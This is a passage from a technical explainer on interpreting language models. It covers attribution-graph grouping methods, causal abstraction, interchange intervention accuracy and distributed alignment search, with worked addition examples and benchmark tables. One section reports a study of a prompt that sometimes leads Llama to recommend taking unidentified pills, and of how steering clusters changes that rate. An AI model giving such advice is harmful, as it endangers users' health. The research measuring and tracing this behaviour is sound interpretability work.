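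A computer does most of the first four steps, although people choose the prompt, the output to explain and the pruning threshold. In the fifth step, a researcher traditionally decides which features to group, which to leave out and what to call each group. This can take one to two hours per graph.

Those choices can leave out a lot. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) compared two groupings of the Dallas graph for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. A human annotator put 21 features into five supernodes, which carried 30% of the influence from the input tokens to the output. The paper's automated method put 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes, which carried 53%.

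Because attention is held fixed, the graph shows what information moves between positions but not why the model attended to those positions. For the indirect object task, it could show the name-movers copying "Mary" but not how the S-inhibition heads reduce their attention to "John". The graph also describes the substitute's calculation, which can differ from the original model's even when the outputs match, so the intervention in the last step is essential.

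### Whether substitute features are needed

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Earlier comparisons had mostly used an MLP's output, which mixes the neurons together. Using the neurons' own activations made circuits about 100 times smaller. A better gradient-based method for estimating each neuron's importance closed most of the remaining gap between neurons and features from sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a larger set of rarely active features.

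They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with sentence openings such as "The parents", which the model should continue with "are" and not "is". About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness, and removing them eliminated nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. They ran these tests on the original model rather than on a substitute, whose errors could have affected the result.

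The sentences followed four simple templates, so this is good evidence for narrow tasks. It fits with Li and Subramani's finding that neuron circuits are specific but vary a lot between less uniform examples. A circuit with few neurons can still have many connections. When Arora and colleagues pruned the connections among 1,000 candidate neurons instead, they needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

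For the Dallas question, they traced 257 neurons in the instruction-tuned version of Llama and selected 23 whose descriptions seemed meaningful. They sorted these by hand into six groups: "Dallas", "Texas", "state", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor between −4 and 4. Scaling any group except "state" could change the model's top answer, and suppressing "Texas" made the model name the capitals of other states.

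The descriptions are evidence that the groups are coherent, and the changed answers show that five of the groups affect the output. But Arora and colleagues chose one factor per group, which makes a striking result easier to find. They also showed that one "say a capital" neuron could change the answer from the capital to the state for most of their 50 questions. The effect of that neuron's group therefore doesn't show that all four members work together.

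### Clustering by causes and effects

The same team automated the grouping step in *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Their system, also called ADAG, groups neurons by which inputs activate them and which outputs they affect. For each prompt, it computes two lists of numbers for every neuron. The first estimates how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the second estimates how much the neuron contributed to each of the top output logits.

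ADAG then compares neurons in pairs. Let $a_{ij}^{c}$ be the cosine similarity of neurons $i$ and $j$'s input lists on prompt $c$, and $b_{ij}^{c}$ that of their output lists, with negative values set to zero. The overall similarity is the harmonic mean of the two, averaged over the set $C_{ij}$ of prompts where both neurons appear:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{|C_{ij}|}\sum_{c \in C_{ij}} \frac{2\,a_{ij}^{c}\,b_{ij}^{c}}{a_{ij}^{c} + b_{ij}^{c}}.$$

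The harmonic mean is high only if both similarities are high. Two neurons with an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1 score 0.18, although their ordinary average is 0.5. If they push the output in opposite directions, they score 0. ADAG treats the scores as the strengths of links in a network and uses spectral clustering to divide the network into clusters with strong links inside and weak links between them. Language models then write and score a description of each cluster. The researchers still choose the number of clusters, which was 64 for state capitals, 20 for medical advice and 256 for addition.

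With 64 clusters, almost no pairs within a cluster had completely opposite effects, compared with 10.3% of pairs under k-means, a standard clustering method. However, the clusters were only weakly separated, with a silhouette score of 0.19. This score ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when members of a cluster resemble each other more than they resemble members of neighbouring clusters.

Steering tests whether the clusters affect the output. On the Dallas question, Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting the "capital city first token" cluster to zero made "Texas" the top answer at 93.4%. Removing the "Dallas Texas" cluster reduced "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Removing any of the other 23 clusters the team tested left "Austin" above 87%.

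They also studied a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to recommend taking unidentified pills. The table gives the share of 50 responses that contained harmful advice after they removed a cluster or doubled its activations. Without any change, the share was 28%.

| Cluster label | Removed | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
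| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

Removing and doubling each of the first two clusters has large, opposite effects, which is good evidence that they influence the advice. The second responds to the word "ridiculous" in the prompt. The other two labels are misleading. Removing "medication safety deflection" should have made the advice more harmful, but it eliminated the harmful responses. Removing "unsafe pill advice framing", which should have reduced harmful responses, made them more common. So a label can be a poor guide to a cluster's causal role, even when the cluster clearly has one. The steering experiments also lack a comparison with random clusters of the same size.

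The results for addition are weaker. For 18 + 24, ADAG found clusters with labels such as "sums near 42" and "correct even sums", but removing or doubling any one of more than 50 clusters left 42 as the top answer. Some small changes fit the labels. Removing "correct even operand sums" raised the probabilities of the odd answers 41 and 43 to 2.8% and 1.5%. But after "sums near 42" was removed, the probability of 42 was still 93.8%.

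This sum has a carry, because 8 + 4 = 12. If one cluster were the only source of the carry, removing it should favour 32, but 32 never reached 1%. This is evidence against a carry variable confined to one of these clusters, but the variable could still be spread over several clusters or have a backup. Removing pairs of clusters could help distinguish these cases.

### Having a language model form the groups

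A simpler approach is to group features by their descriptions. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) used GPT-5 mini to do this for graphs of transcoder features from Gemma-2-2B. GPT-5 mini wrote a short description of each feature, based on five passages that strongly activated the feature and the output tokens the feature promoted or suppressed. It then grouped the 50 most influential features, assigned the rest to groups in batches, and finally merged or dropped groups. Small graphs cost about 5 cents each.

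Patel and colleagues measured coherence with two tests. In one, a language model is given a group's description and ten features, and must pick the one that belongs to the group. In the other, it must pick the five passages out of ten that activate features in the group. The table gives results on 15 graphs that people had already annotated. The automated groups come from the 100 most influential features, which made them fairly close in size to the human groups.

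| Grouping | Right feature | Right passages |
|---|---|---|
| Automated | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The automated groups did at least as well as the human ones, and the ordering of the three was similar with two other judges. But the first test may favour the automated groups, because its wrong options come from ungrouped features and the annotating model was told to leave out features that seemed irrelevant. This makes the right feature easier to spot.

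On 100 questions like the Dallas one, the method found a group for the intermediate state or country 97 times. The annotating model received each question and the model's top three predictions, so it could have inferred which intermediate step to look for. Steering provides separate evidence, since the probability of the right capital generally fell when the group was removed and rose when it was doubled.

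Patel and colleagues ran the method on about 200 addition problems and got 1,885 groups. In a sample of 20 of these graphs, the judge picked the right feature 87% of the time and the right passages 70% of the time. But only 12 of the 1,885 group names described an arithmetic mechanism. Most referred to a symbol in the input, such as a particular digit or the plus sign, or to a number to output. Patel and colleagues conclude that their scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals the model's structure.

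This weakness is predictable because the method ignores each feature's layer and position and how features affect one another. A feature that detects a carry might be most active on varied passages full of numbers, so the annotating model could easily describe it as "digits".

Patel and colleagues also applied the method to neurons. It grouped only 21.6% of them, compared with 60.2% of transcoder features, and sometimes found no group for the intermediate state. Neurons may therefore be good enough for locating a computation but harder to describe than transcoder features. But the comparison depends on GPT-5 mini's descriptions, and a neuron without a clear description can still have a clear effect.

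### Swapping groups

Birardi and Paulo tested their groups against controls that ADAG's steering experiments lack. Their method, probe prompting, measures each feature's activation on four or five extra prompts about the same concepts. For example, one feature peaked on "is" in the Dallas prompt, but in the other prompts it peaked on "is", "the" or "as", usually just before the word "capital". The method therefore labels it "say capital" rather than an "is" detector. Fixed rules assign each feature a role and a name, and features with the same role and name form a group. The researchers tuned the rules' thresholds on earlier examples and didn't measure how much the results depend on those thresholds.

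To test the groups, they suppressed those for one state and amplified those for another. If the groups do what their names describe, the model's answer should change to the second state's capital. One control changed the same number of features in each layer, chosen at random from outside the named groups. Another changed the most influential features, with the same total influence as the named groups. Attention could change during these tests, unlike in the graphs.

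| Question | Pairs | Named groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a character's book | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a product's company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The named groups did better on all four types of question, so their success doesn't come just from changing many features or influential ones. Suppression alone is weak evidence, because on three of the four types, the random control features suppressed the original answer more than the named groups did but rarely produced the intended new answer.

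With Dallas as the target, Birardi and Paulo could also compare their groups with the human ones. Their groups succeeded for 40 of the other 49 states, the human groups succeeded for 38, and the random features never succeeded. This comparison tests only half of the human grouping method, because the automated method produced the groups for the original state in both cases.

The success rates are also the best of several attempts. For each pair, the researchers tried seven combinations of city, state and capital groups, and searched for a better strength if the first one failed. They also searched for better strengths in the controls, so the comparison is still informative, but the 72.8% success rate doesn't measure how often a single planned swap would work. Some successful swaps amplified features that directly promote the new capital. If amplifying "say Austin" produces "Austin", this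 shows that the group affects the output, but not that the model uses "Texas" as an intermediate step.

Even a successful swap of the "Texas" group alone wouldn't show that its features act as one variable, because a few of them could produce the whole effect. If a group stores only the carry in an addition, every state that means "carry" should have the same effect on the rest of the network. Unlike amplifying the group, an interchange intervention can test this by inserting the group's activations from another input. For example, replacing the group's activations during 27 + 64 with those from 38 + 15 should leave the answer at 91, since both sums carry a 1.

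## Testing an algorithm by swapping internal values

An interchange intervention sets an internal variable to the value it takes on a different input. For example, a researcher who thinks a group of neurons stores the carry in a network that adds numbers can make this change in both the network and the addition algorithm, then check whether both give the same answer. The theory of causal abstraction defines what it means for the two to match under every such change.

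### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a mechanism for each variable, which is a rule for computing its value from other variables. The addition algorithm is a causal model with variables for the digits, the carry and the two parts of the answer. A neural network is also a causal model. Its variables are its activations, and its weights and activation functions define the mechanisms.

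An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a fixed value and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. If we set the carry to 0 during 27 + 64, the tens part becomes 2 + 6 + 0 = 8. The ones digit stays at 1 because it doesn't depend on the carry, so the answer is 81. Changing the input from 27 to 21 also removes the carry, but it changes the ones digit too, so the answer is 85.

### The condition for causal abstraction

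Let $L$ be the network and $H$ the algorithm, for "low-level" and "high-level". The map $\tau$ translates the network's inputs and states into the algorithm's, and $\omega$ translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. $H$ is a causal abstraction of $L$ if, for every input $x$ and every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers,

$$\tau\big(L_i(x)\big) = H_{\omega(i)}\big(\tau(x)\big).$$

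Here $L_i(x)$ is the state of the whole network after we run it on $x$ with the intervention $i$ in place. The left side intervenes on the network and then translates the result. The right side translates the input and the intervention, and then intervenes on the algorithm. In a diagram, both routes from the bottom left to the top right have to end in the same state:

$$
\begin{array}{ccc}
\text{algorithm's input} & \xrightarrow{\;\;\text{run with } \omega(i)\;\;} & \text{algorithm's state} \\
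{\scriptstyle \tau}\,\big\uparrow & & \big\uparrow\,{\scriptstyle \tau} \\
\text{network's input} & \xrightarrow{\;\;\text{run with } i\;\;} & \text{network's state}
\end{array}
$$

Without the interventions, this is the consistency requirement for any abstraction. The interventions make it much stricter, because two algorithms that give the same answer on every input can give different answers after someone changes an internal value.

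The condition doesn't restrict how $\tau$ relates individual variables, but constructive causal abstraction does. It assigns each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables, and no two groups overlap. Each group has its own map from activations to values, and these maps together make up $\tau$. Neurons in no group go into a leftover set, which the algorithm ignores.

For example, one component of the made-up addition network from the ablation tests has an activation of 6 if there is a carry and 4 if there isn't. The group for the carry therefore contains only this component, and the group's map sends 6 to 1 and 4 to 0. *Causal Abstraction* allows such a map to leave other activations undefined. The activation of 4.5 that mean ablation produced then has no meaning in the algorithm, and $\omega$ doesn't have to translate it.

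This is one reason to take the new values from real runs. If an activation comes from running the network on 18 + 11, it should mean "no carry", because the algorithm doesn't carry on that sum. The map can still fail if a sum with a carry and a sum without one give the component the same activation. No map could then assign the right value in both cases, so the component couldn't be the carry variable.

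### Swapping the carry

An interchange intervention needs a base input, which both systems process, and a source input, which supplies the new value. With 27 + 64 as the base and 18 + 11 as the source, the test has four steps:

1. Run the algorithm on 18 + 11 and record the carry, which is 0.
2. Run the algorithm on 27 + 64 with the carry set to 0. The answer is 81.
3. Run the network on 18 + 11 and record the activations of the group that supposedly stores the carry.
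4. Run the network on 27 + 64, replace the group's activations with the recorded ones, and let the later layers finish.

If the swap changes the network's answer from 91 to 81, the result matches the algorithm. In the made-up network, the swap changes the component's activation from 6 to 4, so the later part adds no carry and the answer is 81.

Other accounts of the same group predict different answers. The table shows what the network should output for 27 + 64 after a swap from each source.

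| What the group supplies to later parts | 18 + 11 | 38 + 15 | 42 + 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The carry | 81 | 91 | 81 |
| The ones sum, used for both digits of the answer | 89 | 93 | 85 |
| The whole answer | 29 | 53 | 55 |
| Nothing | 91 | 91 | 91 |

If the group encodes only the carry, swapping in its values from 38 + 15 should leave the answer at 91. A different answer would show that the group also transfers something else.

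A swap can therefore distinguish some cases that ablation can't, but not all of them. Suppose the group stores the ones sum, and the only later part that reads it checks whether it exceeds 9. Swapping the group then has the same effect as swapping a carry, whichever input the new value comes from. The carry description is still true, because the map assigns 1 to ones sums from 10 to 18 and 0 to smaller sums, and everything downstream behaves accordingly. But it leaves out that the group holds more detail than the later part uses.

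### Interchange intervention accuracy

Exact abstraction fails if a single intervention gives a mismatch, and few trained networks would pass such a test. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. For a set $D$ of pairs, each with a base $b$ and a source $s$,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\,L_{\text{swap}}(b,s) = H_{\text{swap}}(b,s)\,\big],$$

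where the bracket counts as 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't. Here is an invented example with four swaps.

| Base | Source | Carry inserted | Algorithm | Network | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 + 64 | 18 + 11 | 0 | 81 | 81 | Yes |
| 27 + 64 | 38 + 15 | 1 | 91 | 91 | Yes |
| 18 + 11 | 27 + 64 | 1 | 39 | 29 | No |
| 21 + 34 | 42 + 13 | 0 | 55 | 55 | Yes |

Three of the four match, so IIA is 75%, but this is less impressive than it sounds. In the second and fourth rows, the base and the source have the same carry, so a group with no effect on the output would have matched there too. Only one of the two swaps that should have changed the answer did so correctly. Across random pairs of two-digit sums, the carries agree 50.5% of the time, so such a group would have an IIA of about 50%. To interpret an IIA, we need to know how many of the swaps should change the output.

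IIA is also an average, so it can be high even when the algorithm always fails on one type of input. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) instead measures the worst-case error. And because IIA compares only outputs, even a perfect score doesn't show that the other internal variables agree, as Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*.

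### Distributed alignment search

So far, the carry has had its own neurons. In a network that uses superposition, the carry might instead be a direction that runs across many neurons, each of which also contributes to other variables. Swapping whole neurons would then change those other variables too, or miss part of the carry.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes AND. Its two inputs are 0 or 1, and its two neurons are

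$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2.$$

The network outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. The proposed algorithm stores each input in its own variable and then takes their AND.

With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping the variable for the first input changes the algorithm's answer to "true". In the network, the neurons' values are (−0.34, 0.94) for the base and (0.60, 1.28) for the source. Swapping only $h_1$ gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, so the network still outputs "false". The outputs don't match because each neuron mixes the two inputs.

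The neurons' activations are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating them back gives (0, 1) for the base and (1, 1) for the source. If we replace the base's first coordinate with the source's and rotate the result forward again, the neurons are at (0.60, 1.28). These values add up to 1.88, and the network outputs "true". Every swap made in the rotated coordinates gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

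A function like this rotation is an alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses the activations so that the high-level variables occupy separate coordinates. In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns one:

1. Choose a place in the network, such as the residual stream at one layer and token, and a number of coordinates for the variable. Start with a random rotation $R$.
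2. Run the network on a base and a source, and record the activation vectors $h_b$ and $h_s$ at that place.
3. Rotate both vectors. Replace the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source, and keep the base's other coordinates.
4. Rotate the result back and let the network finish.
5. Compare the output with the algorithm's answer after the matching swap. Adjust $R$ by gradient descent to make the network give that answer a higher probability.
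6. Repeat with many pairs, and then measure IIA.

If $P$ is a matrix that keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the rest to zero, steps 3 and 4 produce the vector

$$h' = R^{\top}\big(P R\,h_s + (I - P) R\,h_b\big).$$

DAS leaves the network's weights unchanged and rotates only the coordinates in which the researcher makes the swap. The rotation loses no information, and it preserves all lengths and angles, which limits what the search can do. Without some limit on the alignment map, the test can become too easy to pass.

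The original method doesn't learn where in the network to look or how many coordinates to swap, so researchers have to try several options. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which looked for causal mechanisms in the language model Alpaca, replaced the search over the number of coordinates with a mask learned together with the rotation.

### The first experiments

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on hierarchical equality, a task from psychology. The input is two pairs of objects. The answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true and (A, B, C, C) is false. They trained a three-layer network to do this perfectly, and then tested three algorithms. The natural one stores whether each pair matches and compares the two results. Another stores only whether the left pair matches, and the last stores only the identity of the first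 object. All three always give the right answer, so accuracy on the task can't distinguish them.

They compared DAS with two ways of assigning variables to whole neurons. One searched through groups of neighbouring neurons, and the other replaced the learned rotation with the closest assignment to whole neurons. The table gives the best IIA in the first layer, where chance is about 0.50.

| Variables in the algorithm | DAS | Search over neuron groups | Closest assignment to neurons |
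|---|---|---|---|
| Both matches | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Left match only | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| First object's identity | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The network seems to compute whether each pair matches, but it doesn't store the two results in separate neurons. The low score for the first object's identity is a useful control because it shows that DAS can't make every variable fit. In the third layer, no setting exceeded 0.53 for both matches, as one would expect if the network had already combined them.

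These scores come from the same data that trained the rotations and are the best of three runs, so they somewhat overstate how well the alignments would do on new inputs. As a check that DAS can't build new behaviour from nothing, Geiger and colleagues also ran it on untrained networks with random weights, which were right only half the time. DAS couldn't raise IIA in small networks, but IIA rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, because a large enough layer contains random structure that the search can exploit. A high IIA from a very wide layer therefore needs a comparison with an untrained network.

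The other experiment tested BERT, a language model, on pairs of sentences that differ in one word. For example, if someone is in a taxi, then they are in a car. Adding "not" to both sentences reverses the inference, so if someone is not in a car, then they are not in a taxi. The proposed algorithm stores whether the first word entails the second and whether there is a negation. DAS found a perfect match in layer 9, while no assignment of these values to whole neurons scored above 0.60 in any layer tested.

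Despite that perfect match, the coordinates for entailment actually stored a pair of words, and BERT computed their relationship later. Geiger and colleagues tested this by keeping the first rotation fixed and learning another one inside those coordinates, to see whether part of them held only the identity of a word. Swapping that part alone gave an IIA of up to 0.98. In the equality network, the same test on the left-match variable gave only 0.51, so that variable couldn't be split into the objects it compares.

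The same check could distinguish a stored carry from a stored pair of digits. Suppose a group holds the 7 and the 4 from 27 + 64, and a later part computes the carry from them. Swapping the whole group would have the same effect as swapping the carry. But if a second rotation could isolate the 7, replacing it with the 1 from 31 + 28 would leave 1 + 4 = 5, which has no carry, and the answer would drop from 91 to 81. If the group stored only the carry, there would be no separate digit to replace.

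### Results on the interpretability benchmark

The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues applies IIA to larger language models and more varied tasks. It trains each alignment on one set of examples and scores it on another, using only questions that the model answers correctly. Besides DAS, it includes methods that learn which existing coordinates to swap, either individual neurons (here, any single coordinates of an activation vector) or features from a sparse autoencoder. The simplest baseline swaps the whole vector.

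One task is answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects. The proposed algorithm finds the position of the right choice and then looks up the letter at that position. To separate the position from the letter, the benchmark changes both the order of the choices and their letters. Suppose the base has choices A to D and the last is right, while the source has choices P to S and the second is right. Swapping in the source's position should change the base's answer from D to B, the second letter in the base, while swapping in the source's letter should change it to Q.

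The table shows IIA for Llama 3.1 8B in percent, averaged across layers, with the best layer in brackets. The rows about cities test whether a method can change one attribute of a city, such as its continent, without changing the others.

| Variable | DAS | Neurons | Autoencoder features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of the right choice | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
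| Position of the right choice | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Position, in science questions | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| City's continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| City's language | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |
| City's country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Carry in addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

DAS has the highest average in every row, as expected, because it is the only one of these methods that uses the algorithm to construct its directions. The other methods use the algorithm only to choose among existing coordinates, or don't use it at all. Autoencoder features never do better on average than plain neurons. The result for the letter is weak evidence of a separate variable, because swapping the whole vector also reaches 100% in the best layer. The position is a harder test, and DAS does much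 better on it than swapping the whole vector.

The benchmark also looks for two signals in GPT-2 small's S-inhibition heads, the position and the name of the repeated person in the indirect object task. The score is the squared error in predicting the gap between the two names' logits. Assigning whole heads to each signal gave errors of 2.45 for position and 2.82 for the name, and DAS reduced these to 2.20 and 2.08. DAS separates the signals somewhat better than whole heads do, but a squared error of 2.20 still means that a typical prediction is off by about 1.5 logits.

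The carry has the lowest DAS average in the table, at 65%. How good that score is depends on the sources used for the swaps. Half the swaps use random sources. The other half use sources with the same tens digits as the base, such as 11 + 71 for the base 17 + 75, and the answer always has to change. A swap that does nothing should therefore score about 25%, since it is right on half of the random pairs and none of the others.

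A swap could also appear to succeed by copying the source's whole answer. For example, setting the carry to 0 in 17 + 75 gives 82, which is also the answer to the source problem, 11 + 71. If the other sources of this kind work the same way, such swaps could score close to 50% without any carry variable. The 45% for the whole vector may partly reflect this. The best DAS result for Llama is above both levels, but not by enough to establish a carry. For Gemma-2 2B, the best result from any method was 44%, and Mueller and colleagues describe its scores as at chance. They suspect that the two models differ because Llama represents a number such as 27 as one token, while Gemma uses a separate token for each digit.

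They hoped that more flexible methods would do better. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a later competition on the benchmark. One team entered two nonlinear versions of DAS. One passes the features through a function that squashes large values, and the other adds a small neural network during training. On Llama, both raised the average for a city's country from 58% to 70%, and for its continent from 75% to at least 83%. The simpler version barely changed the scores for the carry, which were 53% on average and 65% in the best layer. The team submitted no carry result for the other version. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods may find variables that the model doesn't have, so the gains on cities need further checks.

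### Stacking one abstraction on another

A description of a network may have more than two levels. One map could group neurons into gates, and another could group the gates into the variables of an algorithm. Write $G$ for the network of gates, $\tau_1$ and $\omega_1$ for the maps from neurons to gates, and $\tau_2$ and $\omega_2$ for the maps from gates to the algorithm. If both abstractions are exact, then

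$$\tau_2\big(\tau_1(L_i(x))\big) = \tau_2\big(G_{\omega_1(i)}(\tau_1(x))\big) = H_{\omega_2(\omega_1(i))}\big(\tau_2(\tau_1(x))\big).$$

The first equality holds because the gates correctly describe the neurons, and the second because the algorithm correctly describes the gates. The algorithm is therefore an exact abstraction of the neurons and doesn't need a separate test on them.

This works only if the lower map covers every intervention on the gates that the upper map uses. For example, suppose a network computes the carry with two gates. Gate P turns on if both ones digits are at least 5, as in 38 + 15. Gate Q turns on if only one of them is at least 5 but they still add up to 10 or more, as in 27 + 64. The carry is 1 if either gate is on.

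To set the carry to 0 for any base, we have to turn off both gates, so we have to change both groups of neurons at once. If a researcher tested the groups only one at a time, the evidence for the lower map wouldn't cover this change, because the two groups might interact. For example, turning off both might make some backup neurons respond.

When the abstractions are only approximate, their errors can add up. Suppose the neurons and the gates give different outputs after 10% of interventions, and the gates and the algorithm also differ after 10%. If both figures refer to the same mix of interventions, the neurons and the algorithm disagree after at most 20% of them. This limit no longer holds if the gates and the algorithm were compared on a different mix, because the interventions used to compare the neurons with the gates could fall mostly among those where the gates and the algorithm disagree.

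Some measures of error don't add up this way. In *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, Rischel and Weichwald (2021) give the example of a room with two air conditioners. They simplify a model of the room's temperature by ignoring the second machine, then simplify it again by ignoring the first. They set both machines to 100 and measure the error of each step by KL divergence, which researchers also use to score circuits.

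| Simplification | KL divergence | Rischel and Weichwald's measure |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the second machine | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Then ignore the first machine | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Both steps together | 1.52 | 0.37 |

The total KL divergence is more than twice the sum of the divergences for the two steps. The original model predicts a temperature above 1 in 39% of cases, while the formulas for the simplest model give about 1%. (The paper's figure of 0.01% seems to be a mistake.) Rischel and Weichwald prove that with KL divergence, two steps with arbitrarily small errors can have an arbitrarily large total error. With their own measure, the total error is never more than the sum of the errors for the two steps.

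The order of the steps can also matter. According to *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, if an exact abstraction is followed by an approximation of the high-level model, the approximation's error also limits the total error. This limit can fail in the reverse order. One reason is that a map can turn small differences into large ones. For example, if activations above 5 count as a carry, an error that lowers an activation from 5.1 to 4.9 changes the carry from 1 to 0.

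A related problem arises within a single level. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023) proves that a model can be exactly right about how $X$ affects $Y$ and how $Y$ affects $Z$, but wrong about how $X$ affects $Z$. This could happen if $X$ also affects $Z$ without going through $Y$. For example, a researcher could show that the ones digits determine a carry signal and that the carry signal changes the tens digit, but miss another path from the ones digits to the answer.

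### Different algorithms for different inputs

An IIA of 65% or 70% is hard to interpret because the algorithm could be right about most inputs and wrong about the rest, or misleading about all of them. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) tried to separate these cases by using different algorithms to describe the network on different inputs.

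They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, each from 1 to 10. Each of their algorithms has one internal variable, which stores a single number, the sum of two numbers, or the sum of all three. The algorithm then adds any remaining numbers. They used DAS to look for each variable in every layer.

Up to layer 4, swapping internal values revealed each of the three numbers separately, but not the sums of two. By layer 11, it revealed only the total. In between, the variables other than the total had intermediate scores. Of the sums of two numbers, $X + Y$ fitted best, probably because GPT-2 can use $X$ when it processes $Y$ but can't use $Z$, which comes later.

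The total had a perfect score in every layer, even those where the network hadn't added anything yet. Swapping 256 coordinates was enough to transfer everything relevant about the source, so the network gave the source's answer. Pîslar and colleagues call this the trivial model because it is always right but doesn't describe the steps between the input and the answer.

A combined model divides the inputs into sets and assigns an algorithm to each set. For instance, it might store $X + Y$ when $X$ is at most 3, $Y + Z$ when $X$ is between 4 and 6, and only the total when $X$ is larger. On any input, the variables of the other algorithms are switched off. The strength of a combined model is the share of inputs that it doesn't leave to the trivial model:

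$$\text{strength} = 1 - \frac{\text{inputs assigned to the trivial model}}{\text{all inputs}}.$$

Leaving every input to the trivial model gives an IIA of 100% and a strength of 0. Assigning every input to one substantial algorithm gives a strength of 1 but usually a lower IIA. To find a good compromise, Pîslar and colleagues choose a minimum IIA and then divide the inputs as follows:

1. For each algorithm, test swaps between all pairs of the 1,000 possible inputs, in both directions. Score each pair 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how many of its two swaps match.
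2. For each algorithm, rank the inputs by their total scores, and add them to a set one at a time until the next one would push the average score below the minimum.
3. Keep the largest of these sets and assign it to its algorithm.
4. Remove those inputs and repeat. Whatever no algorithm can handle goes to the trivial model.

In layer 7, combined models covered more inputs than any single algorithm when the minimum IIA was between 90% and 100%. At a minimum of 80%, there was no difference.

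They also trained GPT-2 small to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not $X$ and $Y$)". One can evaluate the part in brackets first and then apply the outer "not", or rewrite the expression as "$X$ or not $Y$" and evaluate that. In layer 10, when IIA had to be 100%, each single algorithm covered at most about half of the 64 possible inputs. One combination covered 75%, and another covered 88%. The second used the operator in front of $X$ on some inputs, and on others the value of $X$ after both "nots" had been applied.

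The combination can't cover fewer inputs than its best member, because the procedure starts with the largest set that any single algorithm can cover and only adds to it. The size of the gain is more informative, and the rise from about half of the inputs to 88% is large. But the procedure chooses the sets based on which swaps succeeded, so some inputs may be in a set by luck, especially with only 64 inputs. It also scores only swaps between inputs in the same set, so the 100% doesn't apply to swaps between sets.

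The procedure outputs lists of inputs, which is weaker than a rule for when the network uses each algorithm. A rule such as "the network adds $X$ and $Y$ first when $X$ is small" could be tested on inputs that weren't used to choose the sets. One could look for such a rule to explain Llama's 65% for the carry. If the successful swaps mostly involved one recognisable kind of sum, and new sums of that kind also passed, that would be evidence that Llama uses a carry for some additions and another method for the rest.

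## Checking intermediate steps and omitted parts

An algorithm can match a network's answer after every swap and still be wrong about the intermediate steps. In the made-up addition network from the ablation tests, one component has an activation of 6 if there is a carry and 4 if there isn't. Suppose a researcher proposes an algorithm that sets a variable $V$ to 1 when there is *no* carry and 0 when there is, then adds $1 - V$ to the two tens digits. But the researcher's map translates an activation of 6 to $V = 1$ and 4 to $V = 0$.

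Replacing the component's activation on 27 + 64 with its activation on 18 + 11 changes the network's answer from 91 to 81. The same swap in the algorithm changes $V$ from 0 to 1, which also gives 81. The network and the algorithm agree on every other swap too, so interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%, even though the map assigns the wrong value of $V$ on every input. The test can't detect this error because it copies values from one run to another and compares only the final answers. Relabelling would fix this particular mistake once someone noticed it.

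A description can also leave out a part of the circuit that matters. Suppose a second component supplies a missing carry, but only when the first component's activation is something other than 4 or 6. Swapping activations between ordinary runs always inserts a 4 or a 6, so it never triggers the second component.

### Causal scrubbing

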